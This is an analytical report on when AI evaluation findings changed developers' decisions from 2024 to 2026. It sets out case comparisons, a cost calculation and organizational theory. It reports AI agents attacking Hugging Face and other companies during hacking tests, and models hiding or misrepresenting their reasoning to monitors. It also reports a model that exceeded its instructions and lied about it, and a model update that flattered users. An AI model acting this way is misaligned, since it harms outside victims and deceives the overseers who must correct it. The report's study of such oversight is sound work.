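By late November the worries had spread well beyond three former employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes internal debates at the two companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources. Many employees reportedly no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The models had become difficult to control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to keep such models inside the company or stop training new ones.

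Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and some thought their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when this was expensive, and that it had recently delayed a model's early training to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, it announced its pause in general releases.

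Anonymous sources who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't show how common these fears are. But Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so concern about the pace of development was not limited to a few people.

Keeping the strongest models inside the companies would address only some of the danger. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face caused the damage during a test, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Developers would also have less reason to publish test results for a model they did not sell.

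### Why an incident has more force than a test result

OpenAI got much of the same information from the June alert and the July attack. In both cases, agents in a hacking evaluation were cooperating without permission and attacking systems outside their task. In June, on-call staff let the evaluation continue. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down a family of models, stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest run for over a month. OpenAI learned more from the attack about how far the agents could get, but that alone doesn't explain why its responses differed so much.

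A test result predicts what might happen outside the test, so executives can nearly always find a reason to doubt it, and sometimes they are right. Once agents have broken into a real company, executives can no longer argue that the ability exists only in tests.

A victim can also make an incident public, whereas a developer decides when to publish a bad test score and how to explain it. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. The attack led to a Senate investigation and a lawsuit from California, which gave OpenAI's executives legal and political reasons to act as well as technical ones.

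One of the METR investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get (Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). The main drawback of relying on incidents is that the harm comes first, and a company can't choose how serious the first incident will be. This attack exposed limited data and made a good deal of work for two companies, but an incident with a biological weapon would be far worse.

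The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test result can stop a launch before anyone gets hurt. But OpenAI cancelled the model in the same week as its second pause, when its agents were in the news almost every day. In testing, the model exceeded its instructions and was dishonest about what it had done, which closely resembled what had gone wrong in July. Executives who had spent two months dealing with the consequences of such behaviour probably found the results easy to believe. It is uncertain whether they would have cancelled the launch on the same evidence in May.

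If so, incidents are valuable partly because they make later tests more persuasive. OpenAI had already based one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra on the Hugging Face attack. Companies could get some of the same benefit from events that do no damage. Soon after the attack, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and have the most serious cases investigated in depth. With such a record, one person at OpenAI might have seen both the message board that one team saw in May and the alert that other staff dismissed in June.

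## What made findings bind: the cases compared

A finding binds when a developer gives something up because of it. The AI cases from 2024 to 2026 vary widely by that measure.

| Case | Finding | Decision still open | What changed | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Nothing above medium risk; a later test suggested "high" for persuasion | Which version to launch, but not when | Nothing known | Symbolic |
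| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Early-warning level for hacking | Unclear, since Google did not date the finding | More frequent tests, plans for faster safeguards | Instrumental, on a small scale |
| o3, April 2025 | Close to High in biology | Safeguards and launch | New monitor for weapons questions | Probably instrumental |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers felt something was off | Whether to launch | Nothing until users complained, then new launch rules | Conceptual |
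| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out dangerous help with biology | Level of protection | Stricter safeguards and security | Instrumental |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Could not rule out High in biology | Level of protection | Stricter safeguards | Instrumental |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Could not rule out High in hacking | Safeguards for customers and for internal use | Customer safeguards only | Instrumental in part |
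| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Tests could no longer rule out replacing junior researchers | Whether the model had crossed a threshold | Little at once; Anthropic soon rewrote its thresholds | Conceptual |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Large advance in writing exploits | Whether to sell it, and to whom | No general sale; a similar model with safeguards followed in two months | Instrumental |
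| Hugging Face alert, June 2026 | Agents reached systems outside their hacking test | Whether to stop the test | Nothing | None |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Agents broke into another company | Whether to continue training | Two-week pause in some training, longer for the largest run | Instrumental |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical in hacking, later confirmed | Development, safeguards and launch | Some work paused, more monitoring, some functions withheld | Instrumental |
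| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and overstepping than earlier models | Whether to launch | Launch cancelled | Instrumental |

Findings changed safeguards much more often than they changed launches. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra were clearly kept from general release because of a test result, and OpenAI's longest training pause came after an actual attack. Seven conditions might explain why some findings had more effect than others.

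### A response fixed in advance

A company that decides beforehand how it will respond to a bad result has less room to explain the result away. The releases of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent fit this idea well. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks already called for stronger safeguards at the relevant threshold, and both companies applied them even though the evidence that the models had reached it was inconclusive.

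But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although no rule required it, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception, which its thresholds don't cover. Rules also had the least effect where following them would have been hardest for the company. OpenAI interpreted a clause so that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need a safeguard the company hadn't finished, and it continued some work on Astra while a rule required it to halt development. A rule written in advance seems to help mainly when the company can bear the consequences of following it.

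The published frameworks have a similar gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Companies scored much higher on their procedures for go/no-go decisions, which set out who decides whether a model may proceed and on what basis. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, and Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored 75%. The other two, xAI and the Canadian company Cohere, scored 10%.

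Companies scored lower on specifying what the decision would have to be. No company scored above 50% for a commitment to halt development if its safeguards proved inadequate, and most scored 25% or less. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Most frameworks therefore identify who will decide but not which result would make them stop.

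Stelling and colleagues graded developers' written safety policies, not whether the developers followed them. They note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share test results. They also used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Their organization, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

### Results before the launch date

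Under OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o in May 2024, an alarming result could change which version the company released, but not the release date. By contrast, Anthropic began preparing the protections for Opus 4 after testing the previous model, so it could still meet its own requirements on time when the final results came in.

Early results give executives a chance to act, but executives still need a reason to do so. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update even though testers had voiced unease beforehand and the company faced no known outside deadline. Developers don't always keep to a planned date either, since OpenAI gave up its October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

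Launch day is also too late a deadline for findings about dangers that arise inside the company. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview widely six weeks before its announcement. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a September 2026 press briefing at which Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside AI companies often run without safeguards and that published tests may not represent how the companies have used them. That summer, Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that Anthropic ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions. To affect decisions about internal use, a result would have to arrive before staff get the model. Anthropic first attempted this with its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview.

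### Someone outside the product line who can delay

There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a safety committee or board stopped a launch the chief executive wanted. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such a committee but 50% for its power to challenge management, which was still the joint highest score, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic was the only company with a clearly defined executive risk officer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to make the decisions or check them.

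The GPT-4o launch gives this condition some support. Safety staff had to ask Mira Murati for more time and could not delay the launch themselves when she refused. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without any known veto by someone independent. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the Astra decision, but it's unclear whether she could have made it alone.

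Outside reviewers made a more general case for independent checks in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that a model was not capable of scheming. The reviewers replied that tests of a model do not guarantee that the company will maintain its oversight or resist economic pressure to weaken it. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that such pressure could undermine its argument but had made no commitments to address it. The reviewers also warned that evidence about one version of a model does not guarantee anything about the next version unless the company controls changes and retests. OpenAI encountered this problem when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users.

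An independent veto might prevent some of these failures, but it might also stop useful products on weak evidence. The cases can't show which would happen more often because no company has really tried such a veto.

### What a delay costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the same test can change one developer's decision but not another's. Suppose a new model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100. The test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

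Of 1,000 such models, 40 are dangerous and 960 are harmless. The test flags 36 of the dangerous models and 96 of the harmless ones, 132 in total. Because 36 of those 132 are dangerous, a positive result raises the chance of danger from 4% to 27%. Among the 868 models that pass, only four are dangerous, so a negative result lowers the chance to about 0.5%.

After a positive result, the expected loss from releasing the model is 27% of 100, or about 27. If a delay causes a loss of 5 and removes the danger, the developer should wait. If the delay causes a loss of 30, releasing the model is the better choice even after a positive result. The developer would then release the model whatever the test result, so the test has no decision value, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

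Now suppose the developer can also release the model with safeguards that cost 2 and remove 90% of the loss:

| Expected cost | Release as planned | Release with safeguards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 27.3 | 4.7 | 5 or 30 |
| After a negative result | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5 or 30 |

The developer now adds safeguards after a positive result, whichever of the two delay costs it faces, and releases as usual after a negative one. This makes the test useful even to a developer that would never delay.

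However, safeguards can also replace a delay. At a delay cost of 5, the developer would have waited after a positive result, but now it releases the model with safeguards because the expected cost of doing so is 4.7. If the developer delayed all 132 flagged models, the only harm would come from the four dangerous models that passed, an expected loss of 400. If it released the flagged models with safeguards, the 36 dangerous ones would add 360. So an inexpensive safeguard can make a test matter to more developers and still leave more danger than a delay would.

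### An affordable middle response

The cases broadly match the calculation. Anthropic and OpenAI had safeguards ready for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and customers' use of GPT-5.3-Codex, and each time they acted on a finding that was far from conclusive. OpenAI had no adequate safeguard ready for its own internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, and it decided that it didn't need one. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was also a middle response, since the company could let defenders use the model without selling it to everyone.

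The GPT-4o update is evidence against this condition, because OpenAI launched it even though a short delay for more tests would have been only a minor setback. Executives have to believe a warning might be serious before they will accept even a minor setback.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of exception. OpenAI apparently had no safeguard that would have made the model acceptable, and it cancelled the model despite the expense. However, it did so at a time when a delay would hurt the company relatively little.

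### A burden of proof that "cannot rule out" can trigger

A company's response also depends on how likely danger must be before it acts. With the invented numbers, safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of danger is above about 2.2%. A delay costing 30 would be worth it only if that chance were above 30%, even with no safeguards available.

An untested model, with its 4% chance, should therefore have safeguards until a test clears it. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 worked much like this. A company that required proof, meaning a chance above 50%, would do nothing after a positive result, which raises the chance only to 27%.

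When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and when it first restricted work on Astra, it reasoned much as Anthropic had. It had been less cautious with o3.

But a company can apply the burden of proof to some questions and not others. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability but not to its long-range autonomy. Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 but was less strict with Claude Sonnet 4, and later with the research ability of Opus 4.6.

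Companies may also gain a strong reason to change the rule as models improve. If no advanced model can pass the easy tests, every new model needs the stricter response, and the finding no longer helps a company tell models apart. Anthropic cited the ambiguity of its thresholds as one reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause.

### Why test if the result cannot change anything?

In the calculation above, a developer that would never delay and has no safeguards to add gains nothing from the test. Organizations often gather such information anyway. In 1981, the organizational scholars Martha Feldman and James March observed that organizations collect information they never use, request reports that nobody reads, and "act first and receive requested information later". Their explanation, according to Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), is that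 gathering information signals that the people in charge are competent and have decided properly, even if the information did not influence them.

They also gave more ordinary explanations. The people who collect information are often not the people who use it, and managers who expect criticism later may gather more than they need now. Organizations also collect a lot of information to watch for problems, and most of it affects no decision unless something needs correcting.

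The GPT-4o launch partly fits their description, though OpenAI's fallback plan suggests signalling wasn't the only purpose of the tests. OpenAI also reported that its new model, Astra, had become much harder to monitor, which a company interested only in looking competent would not have done.

Feldman and March also pointed out that people use information strategically to win arguments, so decision-makers learn to distrust it. An executive who thinks the safety team always wants more time may therefore dismiss a justified warning. Agreeing beforehand on what a score means would help, because neither side could then adjust its interpretation to suit the result.

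Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt the rules and departments society expects of them because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. Strictly following the rules can interfere with the work, so organizations often keep them on paper while making their goals vague, limiting inspection and leaving staff to solve practical problems informally. Meyer and Rowan called this "decoupling" and expected it where outsiders find results hard to judge. They observed, for instance, that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

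Customers can see whether a model writes good software, but protection against catastrophe is very hard to judge because nobody can see a disaster that a safeguard prevented. Some of what AI companies have done looks like decoupling. Many published similar frameworks after the Seoul summit, and OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures in its separate framework for California and the European Union.

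However, Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out large parts of their frameworks, including the safeguards for Opus 4 and Astra. Both have also let outsiders examine some of their work, whereas Meyer and Rowan would expect them to avoid inspection. The decoupling is therefore partial, because the companies mostly follow the rules that require safeguards but interpret or rewrite the ones that would stop work. They may be sincere in this, since Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organizations often try hard to make things succeed.

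### Protected channels for testers and outsiders

Several warnings were weakened or delayed on the way to the people who could act on them. Information that staff learned from the June 2026 alert did not reach OpenAI's incident leaders in time, and one team's specific complaint about flattery may never have reached the people who approved the GPT-4o update. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, former colleagues reportedly became afraid to speak openly.

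On the other hand, the findings behind the Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra decisions came from the companies' own testing, and there is no sign that the testers needed protection. Protected channels for raising concerns probably matter most for warnings without a score, such as a tester's unease or an odd event during a test. Ordinary review procedures handle scores fairly well, but they may not make anyone responsible for passing on a suspicion.

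Some companies have promised to protect employees who raise concerns. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 scores of 90% for encouraging staff to speak up. Anthropic's 2025 policy let employees report possible breaches anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation, and planned a way for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to reach the board.

Outside evaluators had much weaker guarantees. All twelve companies scored zero for a commitment to let outsiders write their findings independently and without suppression. METR carried out twelve of the fifteen model evaluations it lists in partnership with developers, so it depends heavily on their cooperation. In METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organization proposes working with developers to publish evidence on three questions about AI inside the companies:

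- whether training might be hiding signs of worse misalignment
- whether agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable models

Regular studies of this kind would depend less on an invitation after something has gone wrong, though a developer could still refuse to take part.

### Enforcement from outside

When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic shut both models down, although it disagreed about how serious the finding was. This is the most direct case of an authority making a finding bind. The danger is that a government can act quickly on a finding it has misunderstood.

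Developers made most of the costly responses without a legal order. No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview or OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex led to no known action under California's law. The possibility of lawsuits and investigations may still have influenced executives, especially after the Hugging Face attack.

The calculation above assumed that the developer cares about the whole loss of 100, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Suppose the developer expects to bear only a twentieth of the loss. After a positive result, its own expected loss is 1.4, less than the 2 that the safeguards cost, so it would release the model without them. If lawsuits or fines raised its share to a tenth, its expected loss would be 2.7 without safeguards and about 2.3 with them, including their cost, so it would add them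 even if it considered only its own losses.

Penalties therefore have to be large and likely enough to change that comparison. California's maximum fine per violation is only a thousandth of the financial damage that its law counts as catastrophic. A company may fear the publicity and other lawsuits more than the fine. The Mythos Preview decision suggests that some executives also care about harm to the public for its own sake.

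### When rivals do not wait

Competition makes a delay more expensive, because customers can go elsewhere, and it can also reduce the harm that a delay prevents. Suppose a delay costs 20 and half of the expected harm would happen anyway because a rival is releasing a similar model. Waiting after a positive result would then prevent a loss of about 14 instead of 27. Since 14 is less than the cost of the delay, the developer releases a model it would have held back if it had no rival.

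Some companies have written this reasoning into their frameworks. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had a similar clause until February 2026, arguing that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta's commitment to stop development applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a rival's equally capable model could remove the obligation.

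A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint protects few people if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together. If one company relaxes a safeguard, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer reduces this danger somewhat. No company openly used such a clause in the cases in the table, but competition did influence Anthropic's decision to stop promising an unconditional pause.

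A shared rule could help by making all developers wait. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed one for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart such systems become relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

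OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI would already find that standard difficult to meet, because it had reported a substantial decline in how well people could monitor Astra's written reasoning (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026).

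OpenAI argued that careful companies would fall behind without shared rules, and said its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". In a related proposal that month, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it had called for common measurements and a common way of reporting incidents.

The November proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, but it has no means of enforcement. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes what it would require today, though companies have to agree on a measure before they can agree on a limit.

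However, perplexity may be the wrong measure, even though it is a single number that companies could compare if they used the same text. A model's dangerous abilities also depend on its later training and the software around it. Improved supporting software, for example, made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting flaws without changing its ability to predict text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its products became much more dangerous.

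### How far the comparison can be trusted

Nine of the thirteen cases in the table come from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google. OpenAI's large share partly reflects how much it publishes and how often its employees talk to reporters. Companies that disclose little, such as xAI, are missing, and they may behave differently.

The conditions also tend to occur together. For Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the companies had a rule, early warning from previous models, a burden of proof that favored caution, and finished safeguards. Nobody can tell from two such cases which of these mattered most, or whether one would have been enough. Most of the responses that required the largest sacrifices came in 2026, when the models were also more dangerous and the companies were under more scrutiny. The severity of the findings may explain the companies' responses better than any difference in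 organization.

Companies wrote most of the accounts of their own decisions and had reasons to appear responsive to evidence. The leaks about GPT-4o and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provide some independent evidence, but leaks usually come from people who are unhappy with a decision. Publication dates also don't establish when a company first saw the results. METR published its evaluation of GPT-4o almost three months after the launch and its evaluation of o3 on launch day, but OpenAI may have seen the results earlier.

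The largest gap is decisions that never became public. A company may have abandoned a model after a bad test, which would make findings look less influential than they are. Another may have ignored a warning and been lucky. OpenAI disclosed the June alert only after its agents had attacked another company, and outsiders would probably never have heard of it otherwise.
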